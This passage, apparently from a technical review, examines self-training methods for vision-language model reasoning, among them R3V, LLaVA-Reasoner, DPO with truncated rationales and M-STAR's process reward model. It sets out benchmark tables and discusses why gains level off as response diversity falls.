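All the results above depend on GPT-4o for the warm-up. Cheng and colleagues also tried R3V without GPT-4o, applying it to Qwen2-VL, a newer and stronger model, on GeoQA alone. Accuracy rose from 17.11% to 51.72%, and test-time selection with three attempts raised it to 57.96%, above the 55.17% that GPT-4o scored on GeoQA without training. The only outside supervision was the answer key, so a sufficiently capable model can start the loop without rationales from a teacher.

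The size of the jump is harder to interpret. GeoQA questions offer four options, so blind guessing would get about 25%, and a starting score of 17% suggests that many attempts didn't settle on any option. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish with a usable answer. Qwen-VL also started below chance on GeoQA, at 15.14%. Fine-tuning on short answers alone raised its score to 33.03%, and R3V raised it to 39.25%, so about three quarters of R3V's gain was possible without rationales. The Qwen2-VL experiment has neither a short-answer version nor a STaR version, so the share of its gain that came from self-written reasoning is unknown.

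## LLaVA-Reasoner: self-generated rationales against GPT-4o's

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple came close to making the comparison missing from the R3V experiments. They had GPT-4o write rationales for about 193,000 training questions and trained LLaVA-Reasoner on them. They also trained the same base model on 260,000 rationales it had written itself, and reported this experiment in an appendix.

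The base model is an open LLaVA-NeXT model with about 8 billion parameters, and the *LLaVA-Reasoner Model Card* dates the training to September 2024. The scores are now only of historical interest, since Wang and colleagues beat LLaVA-Reasoner's best MathVista result (52.1%) within a month. The comparison between the two sources of rationales remains more useful, because it uses the same base model and pool of questions for both.

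### How GPT-4o wrote the rationales

The questions come from nine datasets that already had short answers. ChartQA supplied 26,000 of the questions. The other eight datasets cover everyday knowledge about photographs (A-OKVQA), documents (DocVQA), infographics (InfoVQA), text in photographs (TextVQA), science (AI2D and ScienceQA) and mathematics (MathVision and G-LLaVA).

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with its image and reference answer. They instructed it to derive the answer from visual details, without stating the answer at the start or mentioning that the reference was correct. GPT-4o then gave its own answer on the last line, and they dropped every example in which that answer differed from the reference.

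This is close to STaR's rationalization step, except that a stronger model writes the text. As in STaR, the model may make up reasoning to fit the answer, and the filter can't detect this.

The filter also removes some good reasoning. One photograph shows a sign for "Dr. Eileen Eng Dentist", and the question is which part of the body the doctor works on. The annotator chose the heart, but GPT-4o read the sign and answered "teeth", so the filter discarded the example. If GPT-4o had given the annotator's answer, a rationale for a false answer would have stayed in the training data. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often that happened.

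### What short answers teach

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on four mixtures of data. Two contain almost no rationales, but even these include 450 "format" examples, 50 from each dataset, which show the model how to lay out a rationale and mark its final answer. Without these examples, the base model often ignored a request to reason first, and either refused to answer or answered before explaining.

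Training on the format examples shapes the layout of the model's responses more than their reasoning. On the bar chart with 14 food items, the model trained only on these examples named 13 foods in one attempt and then reported a total of 12. Only 3 of its 32 attempts at that question were right.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over eight benchmarks. Seven of them match training datasets and the eighth is MathVista.

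| Training mixture | Short answers | GPT-4o rationales | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 450 | 450 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Short answers | 193,000 | 450 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| Rationales | 450 | 193,000 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| Both (LLaVA-Reasoner-SFT) | 193,000 | 193,000 | 72.8 | 74.4 |

All four mixtures also contain 2,000 general instruction examples, and the last two contain 16,000 extra mathematics examples from G-LLaVA.

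Training on short answers raised direct accuracy by 5.6 points but accuracy with reasoning by only 2.9. The resulting model did better when it answered without reasoning. About 70% of the 2.9-point gain came from the two science benchmarks. On ChartQA, where many questions need arithmetic, accuracy with reasoning rose by 0.6 points, and on MathVista it fell by 1.7.

Training on GPT-4o's rationales raised accuracy with reasoning by 10.5 points. It also raised direct accuracy by 4.2 points, even though the training mixture had only 450 short answers. The gain in direct accuracy is less dependable. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ChartQA's rationales and the format data alone, accuracy with reasoning on ChartQA rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, while direct accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 70.8%.

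### Training on 260,000 of the model's own rationales

The self-training experiment starts from the short-answer model, which had been trained on 193,000 answers but only 450 rationales. GPT-4o apparently wrote those rationales, since a diagram in the version Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 shows the format examples as a sample of the larger dataset. The experiment therefore still relies on a teacher, but teacher-written text is a very small share of the training data. R3V used at least 536 GPT-4o rationales for each task, while this experiment used 50 per dataset.

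The short-answer model generated 32 rationales for each training question. Zhang and colleagues kept up to three per question that ended in the known answer and fine-tuned on the resulting 260,000. They named the new model LLaVA-Next-STaR, although the procedure is rejection-sampling fine-tuning without STaR's hints or repeated rounds.

The first three columns of scores below are for reasoning first. "Distilled" is LLaVA-Reasoner-SFT, the model trained on both GPT-4o's rationales and short answers.

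| Benchmark | Before self-training | Self-trained | Distilled | Self-trained, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| ChartQA | 71.8 | 77.9 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| DocVQA | 68.8 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| InfoVQA | 38.6 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 47.4 |
| TextVQA | 63.6 | 25.1 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| AI2D | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| ScienceQA | 85.4 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| MathVista | 38.6 | 42.0 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
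| Average | 65.6 | 64.3 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| Average without TextVQA | 65.9 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 71.9 |

Self-training improved reasoning on seven of the eight benchmarks, but the TextVQA score fell so far that the overall average dropped below its starting point. The model can still read text in photographs, since it scores 72.1% on TextVQA when it answers directly. It may have started giving its final answers in a form that the scoring doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem in another experiment, where fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions alone left a model unable to give short answers and cut its ChartQA score with reasoning to zero. They left the TextVQA drop for future work, and nobody has checked whether it has a similar cause.

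Excluding TextVQA, one round of training on the model's own rationales gained 3.9 points, a little over 40% of the 9.0 points gained by training on GPT-4o's. The share was about two thirds on AI2D and just over half on ChartQA and DocVQA, but 28% on MathVista and 19% on ScienceQA.

The self-trained model looks weaker as a reasoner in the last column. Writing a rationale first raised its score only on ChartQA, left it unchanged on A-OKVQA, and lowered it on the other six benchmarks. On MathVista, the self-trained and distilled models score almost the same when answering directly (44.4% and 44.3%), but reasoning first gains the distilled model 6.3 points and loses the self-trained model 2.4.

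### What else differs between the two models

The five-point gap reflects more than the quality of the rationales. The distilled model also trained on the 16,000 extra mathematics examples, which may account for some of its lead on MathVista.

The two sets of rationales probably cover different questions too. GPT-4o was given the answer, so it could write an acceptable rationale even for a question it would otherwise have failed. The self-trained model wasn't, and a question it failed 32 times contributed no rationale. With at most three per question, 260,000 rationales must come from at least 87,000 questions. The paper doesn't give the actual number, which could be well below 193,000, and the missing questions would mostly be hard ones. This part of GPT-4o's advantage comes from seeing the answer, and self-training could gain it too by using STaR's rationalization step, at the risk of more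 invented observations.

More rounds of sampling might also have helped the self-trained model. It had only one, and those samples came from a model that wrote poor rationales. In R3V, spreading the same number of attempts over several rounds added 3.7 points on average. A second round here would have sampled from a model that scores 77.9% on ChartQA, instead of one that scores 71.8%.

The experiment also provides little evidence about new kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues tested the distilled model on three further benchmarks: OCRBench (reading text in images), MMStar (general image questions) and MMMU. Its average with reasoning was 52.0%, against 47.0% for the format-only model, a gain of 5.0 points, compared with 11.7 on the main eight benchmarks. They report no such test for the self-trained model. Even the distilled model's skill is fairly narrow. It comes within two points of GPT-4o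 on ChartQA (83.0% against 84.7%), but scores only 40.0% on MMMU, where GPT-4o scores 63.6%.

Self-training is cheaper than using GPT-4o's rationales. Zhang and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-4o as a limitation, describing it as industrial-scale use of a paid service. Self-training required about six million attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming 32 for each of the 193,000 questions.

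### Preference pairs after distillation

For the final stage, Zhang and colleagues trained the distilled model with DPO on its own right and wrong attempts, using the answer key to tell them apart. The model wrote all of the new text itself, although it had earlier learned from GPT-4o.

The distilled model made 32 attempts at each question. Zhang and colleagues kept only the questions it got right between 25% and 85% of the time, and randomly paired right attempts with wrong ones, making up to three pairs per question. This gave 64,800 pairs: 24,500 from ChartQA, 18,300 from A-OKVQA and 22,000 from the two mathematics datasets.

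The accuracy range excludes questions the model almost always solves, where the few failures may be slips or errors in the answer key. It also excludes questions it almost never solves, where a right answer is more likely to be luck. A question on which the model only guesses could still pass the lower limit, though, because blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

DPO raised the average score with reasoning from 74.4% to 75.3%, a gain of 0.9 points, although the paper's text gives 1.1. MathVista improved most, by 1.5 points, followed by ChartQA with 1.2. Five of the other six benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points, and ScienceQA fell by 0.1. The paper gives no margins of error, and some of these changes are small enough to be noise, but a rise on seven of eight benchmarks is unlikely to be chance alone.

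As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on RLAIF-V, an existing set of 80,000 pairs made to reduce false statements about images. This raised the average on the main benchmarks only to 74.6%, so the pairs sorted by answer key were clearly better there. On OCRBench, MMStar and MMMU, RLAIF-V did nearly as well, raising the average from 52.0% to 53.2%, compared with 53.5% for the model's own pairs. Most of the gain outside the training tasks therefore didn't depend on pairing right and wrong answers to reasoning questions.

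Zhang and colleagues also used the DPO model to judge rationales. The score of a rationale $y$ is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x,I)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x,I)},$$

which is positive if DPO made the text more likely than it was under the distilled model. The scores were useful for weighting votes. With 64 attempts per ChartQA question, a plain majority vote was right 84.9% of the time and a weighted one 85.4%. On MathVista, with 128 attempts, the figures were 52.2% and 53.3%. Simply taking the attempt with the highest score worked badly on MathVista, at 45.3%, which is lower than the 52.1% that the DPO model gets in ordinary testing with one answer per question.

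### Cutting rationales to 90 tokens

The gains from DPO depended on cutting each response in a pair to its first 90 tokens before training. Zhang and colleagues call this truncation "helpful" in the 2024 version of the paper and "crucial" in the published version. The table shows accuracy with reasoning for different cut-offs.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | 70 tokens | 90 tokens | 110 tokens | Full length |
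|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| A-OKVQA | 86.2 | 86.7 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.7 |

On full-length responses, DPO made the model worse on both benchmarks, by 2.4 points on ChartQA and 0.5 on A-OKVQA. Even a 110-token cut-off was too long for ChartQA. Zhang and colleagues seem to have chosen their cut-off using benchmarks on which they also report results, which would slightly inflate the final scores.

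It is odd that truncating responses to 90 tokens works. The model gives its answer at the end of its response, and rationales in the training data typically run to around 100 tokens, so the cut will often remove the answer, the only part that was checked against the answer key. The pair then contains only the beginnings of two rationales, one that led to a correct answer and one that led to an incorrect answer.

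Those openings may still differ in a useful way. In chart questions the model usually reads the values first and calculates afterwards, so many errors occur early. After the model misreads a bar, the arithmetic that follows can still be sound, and full-length DPO would train the model against that arithmetic too. Zhang and colleagues show a few examples in which the DPO model mainly penalizes the first mistake, such as the word "Beef" where the chart shows lamb. These examples fit the explanation, but they were chosen for illustration, and the explanation was not tested directly.

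Text-only models show a related pattern. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on shortened pairs of chat responses. A GPT-4o judge compared the model's responses with those of a standard baseline, and the win rates were corrected for length. Before DPO, the model won 21.45% of comparisons. Training on full responses raised this to 24.90%, and training on only the first half raised it to 25.19%. Training on only the first quarter gave no gain (21.13%).

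Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between preferred and rejected responses lies near the beginning. That would explain why Zhang and colleagues lost so little by cutting responses short, but not why full-length training did harm. In the chat experiment, full-length training worked about as well as training on half. The tasks also differ, since the tone or quality of a chat response can be clear from its first sentence, while a rationale can go wrong at any step.

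### Why fine-tuning and DPO changed places

Before the self-training experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried DPO on the short-answer model, using ChartQA, and accuracy with reasoning rose by only 0.5 points, from 71.8% to 72.3%. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts raised it by 6.1 points, to 77.9%. After distillation, it was less clear which method worked better, and DPO gave the more even improvement. The table shows accuracy with reasoning after each kind of further training on the distilled model.

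| Further training | A-OKVQA | ChartQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 83.0 | 50.6 |
| DPO on all pairs | 87.0 | 84.2 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning on right attempts, all three sources | 85.4 | 84.4 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning, A-OKVQA only | 87.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Fine-tuning, ChartQA only | 86.7 | 83.9 | 52.0 |
| Fine-tuning, mathematics only | 86.7 | 67.3 | 50.9 |

Fine-tuning on correct attempts from all three sources helped on ChartQA but hurt on A-OKVQA and MathVista. Adding format examples to this mixture restored A-OKVQA to 86.6% but lowered MathVista further, to 47.1%. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss one exception, the run trained only on ChartQA. It came within 0.3 points of DPO on all three benchmarks, but unlike DPO, it lowered direct accuracy on ChartQA and MathVista by one to two points. Fine-tuning could therefore still work after distillation, but the result depended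 heavily on which questions were used.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning suits models that reason poorly, while DPO needs a stronger starting model. Fine-tuning on correct attempts gained 6.1 points for the short-answer model but at most 1.4 for the distilled model. The distilled model had less room to improve, but that can't fully explain the smaller gain, because it still got 17% of ChartQA questions wrong, compared with 28% for the short-answer model.

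A more likely reason is that the models differed in how much they had already been trained on rationales. The short-answer model had been trained extensively on charts and documents but on only 450 rationales. Fine-tuning on 260,000 more trained it directly on every token of a workable rationale. DPO compares two rationales generated by the same model, which has had little training in producing them, and many of the preferred ones may be faulty. Cheng and colleagues also attribute DPO's failure in R3V to faulty preferred rationales.

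The distilled model had already trained on 193,000 rationales from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so training it to imitate its own rationales added little and risked narrowing the kinds of answer it could give. Its incorrect rationales still contained information it had not trained on. DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point, which may explain why DPO's gains were more even.

The comparison on the short-answer model was unequal, however. Zhang and colleagues describe the DPO run as an experiment on ChartQA, while the 260,000 rationales came from the whole training collection, so some of the 6.1 points may come from the additional data. They also don't say whether they shortened the responses in that early DPO run, and full-length responses might have worsened its results.

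Wang and colleagues made a larger comparison of the same kind on InternVL2-8B, which had been trained much more than the short-answer model. Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses from their pairs raised its MathVista score with reasoning from 56.8% to 64.2%. Mixed preference optimization, which imitates the preferred responses and also uses the rejected ones, raised it to 67.0%. The corresponding scores on M3CoT were 57.0%, 67.8% and 79.2%. The rejected responses added more on M3CoT, whose training questions were in the preference data.

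## M-STAR: why repeated rounds of self-training stop helping

LLaVA-Reasoner used only one round of self-training. In December 2024, Liu and colleagues published experiments with many rounds, in which they varied one design choice at a time and tracked how the model changed during training. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their final method is called M-STAR (Multimodal Self-evolving Training for Reasoning). Most of the experiments use MiniCPM-V-2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and none of its rationales come from a larger model.

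M-STAR raised MiniCPM-V-2.5's score on MathVista from 52.6% to 59.5%. But as training went on, the model got better at answering correctly in one attempt and worse at finding at least one right answer in several. Liu and colleagues think further rounds stop helping because the model's responses become less varied.

### Three choices in one loop

Like Zelikman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues treat self-training as reinforcement learning. They divide it into three choices: the training method (where each round starts and how often the model writes new attempts), the reward (which of those attempts it trains on) and the prompts (whether to include questions without known answers).

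The questions come from MathV360K, a collection of mathematical questions about images. Liu and colleagues used half of it, about 180,000 questions, as training data with answers. They hid the answers to the other half and used 750 of those questions as an in-domain test. Their out-of-distribution test was MathVista, which draws many of its questions from existing datasets. In every run, the model trained for 10,000 updates and made 16 attempts per question.

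Small differences between the scores mean little. The standard error of one score is about 1.8 points with 750 questions and an accuracy near 43%, and about 1.6 points for the 1,000 questions in MathVista's public test set.

### A warm-up without a teacher

MiniCPM-V-2.5 tended to answer without reasoning, so it too needed a warm-up. Liu and colleagues gave the model each question with its image and correct answer, and asked for a detailed explanation ending in that answer. They sampled 16 explanations per question, dropped those with a wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 of the rest.

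This applies STaR's rationalization step to every question, with the same risk of invented observations. But it removes the teacher from the stage where R3V and LLaVA-Reasoner both relied on GPT-4o.

The warm-up raised accuracy from 13.6% to 38.8% on the in-domain test, but only from 52.4% to 52.6% on MathVista. Much of the in-domain gain may therefore come from learning the expected form of an answer.

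### Continuous training

ReST-EM and iterative RFT both reset the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, at the start of each round. This discards the running averages of past gradients that common optimizers keep. Continuous self-training carries over the model, the optimizer's state and the learning-rate schedule from round to round. If the rounds are also short, the loop comes close to online reinforcement learning, in which a model always trains on fresh samples.

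| Training | Each round starts from | Optimizer | Questions per round | MathV360K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | – | – | – | 38.8 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset | – | – | – | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| ReST-EM | warm-up model | reset | 180,000 | 42.3 | 55.1 |
| Iterative RFT | latest model | reset | 180,000 | 42.3 | 55.7 |
| Continuous | latest model | carried over | 180,000 | 42.2 | 56.7 |
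| Continuous | latest model | carried over | 45,000 | 43.1 | 57.2 |
| Continuous | latest model | carried over | 11,250 | 41.0 | 56.8 |

Continuous training scores 2.1 points higher than ReST-EM on MathVista. Starting from the latest model adds 0.6 points, keeping the optimizer's state adds 1.0, and shortening the rounds to 45,000 questions adds 0.5. Each gain is smaller than the standard error, and scores rise and fall without a pattern as the round length changes. The advantage of starting from the latest model also conflicts with Singh and colleagues' finding that gains carried over better to a new test when training restarted from the base model.

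Plain fine-tuning on the dataset scored 44.3% on the in-domain test, while the best version of continuous training scored 43.1%. Plain fine-tuning also needs no sampling, but it was 2.4 points behind on MathVista. In R3V, too, training on short answers alone was a strong baseline on the training tasks.

### Scoring the steps

The answer key can't distinguish among rationales that reach the correct answer. To choose among them, Liu and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a rationale. They believe it was the first such model for reasoning about images.

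Human labels for steps are expensive, so they estimated how promising each step was by sampling:

1. Train a separate copy of the model on the warm-up rationales for much longer, and have it write 16 attempts at each of 50,000 questions.
2. Remove duplicates, keep at most four attempts per question, and draw 50,000 attempts from what is left, half of them right and half wrong.
3. Cut each attempt off after each of its steps and have the model finish it $N$ times from there. (The paper gives $N$ as 8 in one place and 16 in another.)
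4. Label the step with the share of completions that reach the right answer.
5. Train the reward model to predict these labels.

If 12 of 16 completions succeed after a step, its label is 0.75. The label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is true. Half of the 50,000 attempts are at multiple-choice questions, and with four options, guessing would give even a useless step a label of about 0.25.

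A rationale's score is the lowest score among its steps:

$$R_p(y) = \min\left(f(s_0), f(s_1), \dots, f(s_m)\right),$$

where $f(s_k)$ is the reward model's score for step $k$. Steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 therefore give the rationale 0.3. During self-training, the answer key first removes every attempt with a wrong answer, and the score then ranks the remaining ones.

| Correct-answer rationales kept | MathV360K | MathVista |
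|---|---|---|
| All | 43.1 | 57.2 |
| Two per question, at random | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| All with a score above 0.2 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Best one per question | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| Best two per question | 45.3 | 59.2 |
| Best four per question | 44.0 | 58.4 |

Keeping the reward model's top two rationales for each question gave the highest scores on both tests and put self-training ahead of plain fine-tuning on the in-domain test. The fairest comparison is with two rationales chosen at random, because the number per question is the same. In that comparison, the reward model adds 4.3 points in-domain and 3.7 on MathVista, about twice its apparent gain over keeping everything.

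The reason random selection did worse than no selection is less obvious. Liu and colleagues suggest that it increases the proportion of noisy rationales. Random selection doesn't change that proportion within a question, but it does increase hard questions' share of the training set. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, keeping at most two correct-answer rationales per question after 16 attempts raises that share from about 3% to about 14%. Right answers to hard questions are more often lucky, so the training set gets noisier. The model also sees fewer different solutions to each question.

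### A poor verifier but a useful ranker

Liu and colleagues found that the reward model was bad at picking right answers. They sampled attempts at the validation questions and compared three ways of choosing an answer: a plain majority vote, a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, and the single attempt with the highest score. With fewer than 16 attempts, both score-based methods did worse than the plain vote.

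A reward model used as a verifier has to recognise fluent rationales that go wrong, perhaps because the vision-language model misread a number in the image. During self-training, checking answers against the answer key has already removed most of these, so the reward model only has to prefer the cleaner rationales among those that reach the correct answer.

The rationales the reward model ranked in the top two had fewer steps than the other correct ones, and GPT-4o rated them as more relevant to the question. In a random check, Liu and colleagues found irrelevant steps but no incorrect ones. Cheng and colleagues had found many errors in Qwen-VL rationales that reached correct answers, so MiniCPM-V-2.5 may reason better, or the check may have been too small to catch errors. Liu and colleagues also left out a simple control, which is to keep the two shortest correct rationales. If the benefit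 comes mainly from brevity, this might work as well without a reward model.

Later reward models were better verifiers. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same sampling idea on a larger scale, with about 400,000 solutions and 2 million labelled steps, and counted a step as correct if at least one of 16 completions succeeded. When InternVL2.5-8B wrote eight attempts per question, picking the one it scored highest beat a majority vote by 2.4 points on average over seven benchmarks, and with 128 attempts the lead grew to 3.1. Labelling steps by sampling therefore does not necessarily produce a verifier as weak as M-STAR's. *VRPRM* (2025) reports much larger gains from a reward model that reasons about the image before it scores a step. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised InternVL2.5-8B's average on six benchmarks from 36.9% to 58.7%, while VisualPRM added 6.1 points.

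Finding individual errors remains hard. The VisualPRM team also released a test with 26,950 human-labelled steps. Random guessing scores 50 on this test, and VisualPRM scores 62.0. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports 62.23 as the best overall score among the methods it compares, although it calculates the overall score somewhat differently.

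### Questions without answers

Self-training would depend less on labeled data if it could also use questions without known answers. To test this, Liu and colleagues added the half of MathV360K whose answers they had hidden. They chose a substitute answer to each question by a vote among the model's attempts, weighted by the reward model, and added the best two rationales that agreed with it to the training set. For comparison, they ran another version with the true answers to these questions.

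| Added questions | Reward model | MathV360K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 43.1 | 57.2 |
| True answers, from the start | no | 42.5 | 58.2 |
| None | yes | 45.3 | 59.2 |
| True answers, from the start | yes | 42.9 | 59.1 |
| Voted answers, from the start | yes | 43.3 | 58.2 |
| Voted answers, after 25% of training | yes | 42.4 | 57.6 |
| Voted answers, after 50% of training | yes | 42.9 | 58.2 |
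| Voted answers, after 75% of training | yes | 45.0 | 58.8 |

No version with added questions beat the best model without them. Adding the questions very late hurt performance the least, probably because they then made up only a small part of training.

Liu and colleagues say that repeated rounds stop helping because the reward model can't verify answers without the answer key. That can't be the whole explanation, since using the true answers helped no more than using the voted ones on the in-domain test, and both versions lost at least 2 points there. Another possible cause is the fixed length of training, which a longer run would have tested. Every run had 10,000 updates, so doubling the number of questions roughly halves the training on each.

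The experiment therefore shows little benefit from adding more questions of the same kind, with or without answers. It doesn't settle whether training without an answer key can work in general. Later methods do train without one, though *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) leaves open how such a system could improve beyond the ability of its own judge.

### Why the gains level off

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 250 validation questions after each round of training. They measured accuracy on a single answer per question, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and pass@k with up to 16 sampled attempts. Accuracy rose during training while pass@k fell.

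For example, suppose a model solves one question with probability 0.5 per attempt and another with probability 0.1. On average, a single attempt is right 30% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts is right 91% of the time. After training, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.01. A single attempt is now right 40.5% of the time because the model is more reliable on the first question, but the average chance of at least one success in 16 attempts has dropped to 57% because it rarely solves the second.

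This harms the next round, because a question the model no longer solves in 16 attempts contributes nothing, and the model has little chance of learning to solve it again. In reinforcement learning terms, the model exploits what already works and stops exploring.

Singh and colleagues saw the opposite in text-only mathematics, where ReST-EM raised pass@k. Their runs were short and restarted from the base model in each round, whereas M-STAR keeps training the same model. Either the shorter runs or the restarts could have contributed to the different result, but Liu and colleagues didn't track pass@k for ReST-EM on images.

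M-STAR's own measure, Reward-Pass@2, is the share of questions for which at least one of the reward model's two top-ranked attempts is right. If 16 attempts include three right ones and the reward model ranks them third, fifth and ninth, the question counts for pass@16 but not for Reward-Pass@2. The measure therefore depends on both how varied the attempts are and how well the reward model ranks the right ones. It rose early in training but soon stopped rising.

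### Adjusting the temperature

Pass@k fell more slowly when Liu and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 98% at $T=0.5$, 88% at $T=1$ and 73% at $T=2$. A high temperature produces more varied rationales but also more mistakes, and the best balance can change as the model changes.

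Every two rounds, M-STAR tries 14 temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.6, on the validation questions and uses the one with the highest Reward-Pass@2. Maximizing pass@k alone would favour variety even when the reward model couldn't pick out the good attempts.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Reward-Pass@2 doesn't quite match the training procedure. Training uses the answer key to remove wrong attempts before the reward model ranks the rest. Reward-Pass@2 has no such filter, so it partly tests how well the reward model tells right answers from wrong ones, which it does less well than ranking correct ones. With only 250 validation questions, chance will also decide some choices between neighbouring temperatures.

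The adjustment slowed the fall in pass@k but hardly changed the main model's accuracy, which rose from 59.2% to 59.5% on MathVista. The two smaller models in the next table gained somewhat more.

### Smaller models

Liu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Phi-3.5-Vision (about 4 billion parameters) and InternVL2-2B (2 billion). The table shows MathVista accuracy.

| Training | MiniCPM-V-2.5 (8B) | Phi-3.5-Vision (4B) | InternVL2-2B |
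|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Warm-up | 52.6 | 49.3 | 47.6 |
| ReST-EM | 55.1 | 50.5 | 47.9 |
| Continuous | 57.2 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| With reward model | 59.2 | 53.2 | 48.8 |
| With adjusted temperature | 59.5 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

M-STAR helped the smallest model much less than the two larger ones. Over five benchmarks, it raised the warm-up model's average by 3.9 points for both larger models, but by only 0.5 for the smallest, InternVL2-2B (from 52.8% to 53.3%), which got slightly worse on two of the benchmarks.

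On MathVista, the models' calculation improved much more than their chart reading. InternVL2-2B gained 18.8 points on word problems but lost 1 to 3 points each on figures, textbook questions and general image questions. MiniCPM-V-2.5 improved on every type of question, gaining 12 points on geometry but only about 1 on figures.

To save computation, Liu and colleagues reused MiniCPM-V-2.5's warm-up rationales and reward model for both smaller models. InternVL2-2B's average over the five benchmarks rose from 26.2% to 52.8% during the warm-up, when it was learning from rationales written by a model four times its size. Nearly all of its improvement therefore came from distillation, although much of that improvement may have been learning to give usable answers.

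### Does reinforcement learning narrow other vision-language models?

Most later evidence on diversity comes from GRPO instead of repeated filtering, but the two kinds of training favour correct attempts in similar ways. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on Geometry3K and tested it on two sets of mathematical image questions, leaving out multiple-choice questions to limit guessing. The trained model did better than the original with few attempts but worse with many. The team also read the rationales for eight of the hardest questions that the models had solved, and found that each model had produced at least one sound rationale for seven of them.

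Their text-only experiments suggest a limit to what M-STAR's temperature rule can do. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original's, pass@k improved but stayed below the original's. A model that has dropped a way of solving a problem may not recover it by choosing tokens more randomly. (A teacher can supply new ways, and in their text-only comparison a distilled model did have a higher pass@k than its base.)

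Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, measured response diversity directly during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They sampled ten responses per question and used another model's numerical representations of the text to calculate how much the responses differed in meaning. Diversity dropped sharply within the first 20 training steps. They also compared four published reasoning models with their base models and found that the base models solved more problems when every model had a few attempts per problem, up to four. Guessing may explain part of that result, because some of the benchmarks have multiple-choice questions, where a model that varies its guesses benefits more from extra attempts.

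Their remedy, MUPO, sorts the responses to a question into groups with similar reasoning, compares rewards within each group, and adds a bonus for differing from the other groups. It beat strong baselines by 2% to 7% on average. *ReLaX* (2025) likewise found that training on images soon settled into a rigid pattern, and raised scores by encouraging exploration. *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (2025) raised pass@k after training by reusing some of the base model's internal activations.

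In an experiment closer to M-STAR, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) traced the plateau to the mix of questions. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, they ran five rounds of filtered fine-tuning on Qwen2-VL-7B, restarting from the base model each time. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. Sampling 16 attempts per question instead of 4 gave a 3.9-point lead after the first round, but the lead had disappeared by the fifth.

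The easiest of five difficulty levels supplied 51% of the correct rationales, and the hardest supplied almost none. Each round, questions the model always solved made up a larger share of the training set. Rationales for the hardest questions shrank by more than half, to 136 tokens, and ended up shorter than those for easy questions. M-STAR risks the same problem because its reward model gives higher scores to rationales with fewer steps.

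Guo and colleagues tried several ways to restore the balance. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks after the last round, with 8 or 16 attempts per question.

| Training data | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct rationales | 40.98 | 41.36 | 48.32 | 49.60 |
| At most four per question | 41.78 | 42.43 | 49.36 | 47.94 |
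| Repeats, so that solved questions count equally | 42.78 | 42.28 | 49.99 | 51.86 |
| New attempts from partway through correct rationales | 42.33 | 43.94 | 50.84 | 50.03 |

Repeating rationales for hard questions and restarting from partial solutions both helped in all four settings, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. A simple cap was less reliable. Guo and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, but their explanation fits M-STAR's: if hard questions disappear from the training data, the model becomes less and less likely to solve them.

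Text-only work supports this connection. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), most updates in ordinary reinforcement learning go to problems that the model can already solve with enough attempts, and training on those problems lowers pass@k for large $k$. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So the narrowing depends on which questions the model trains on and isn't inevitable in reinforcement learning.

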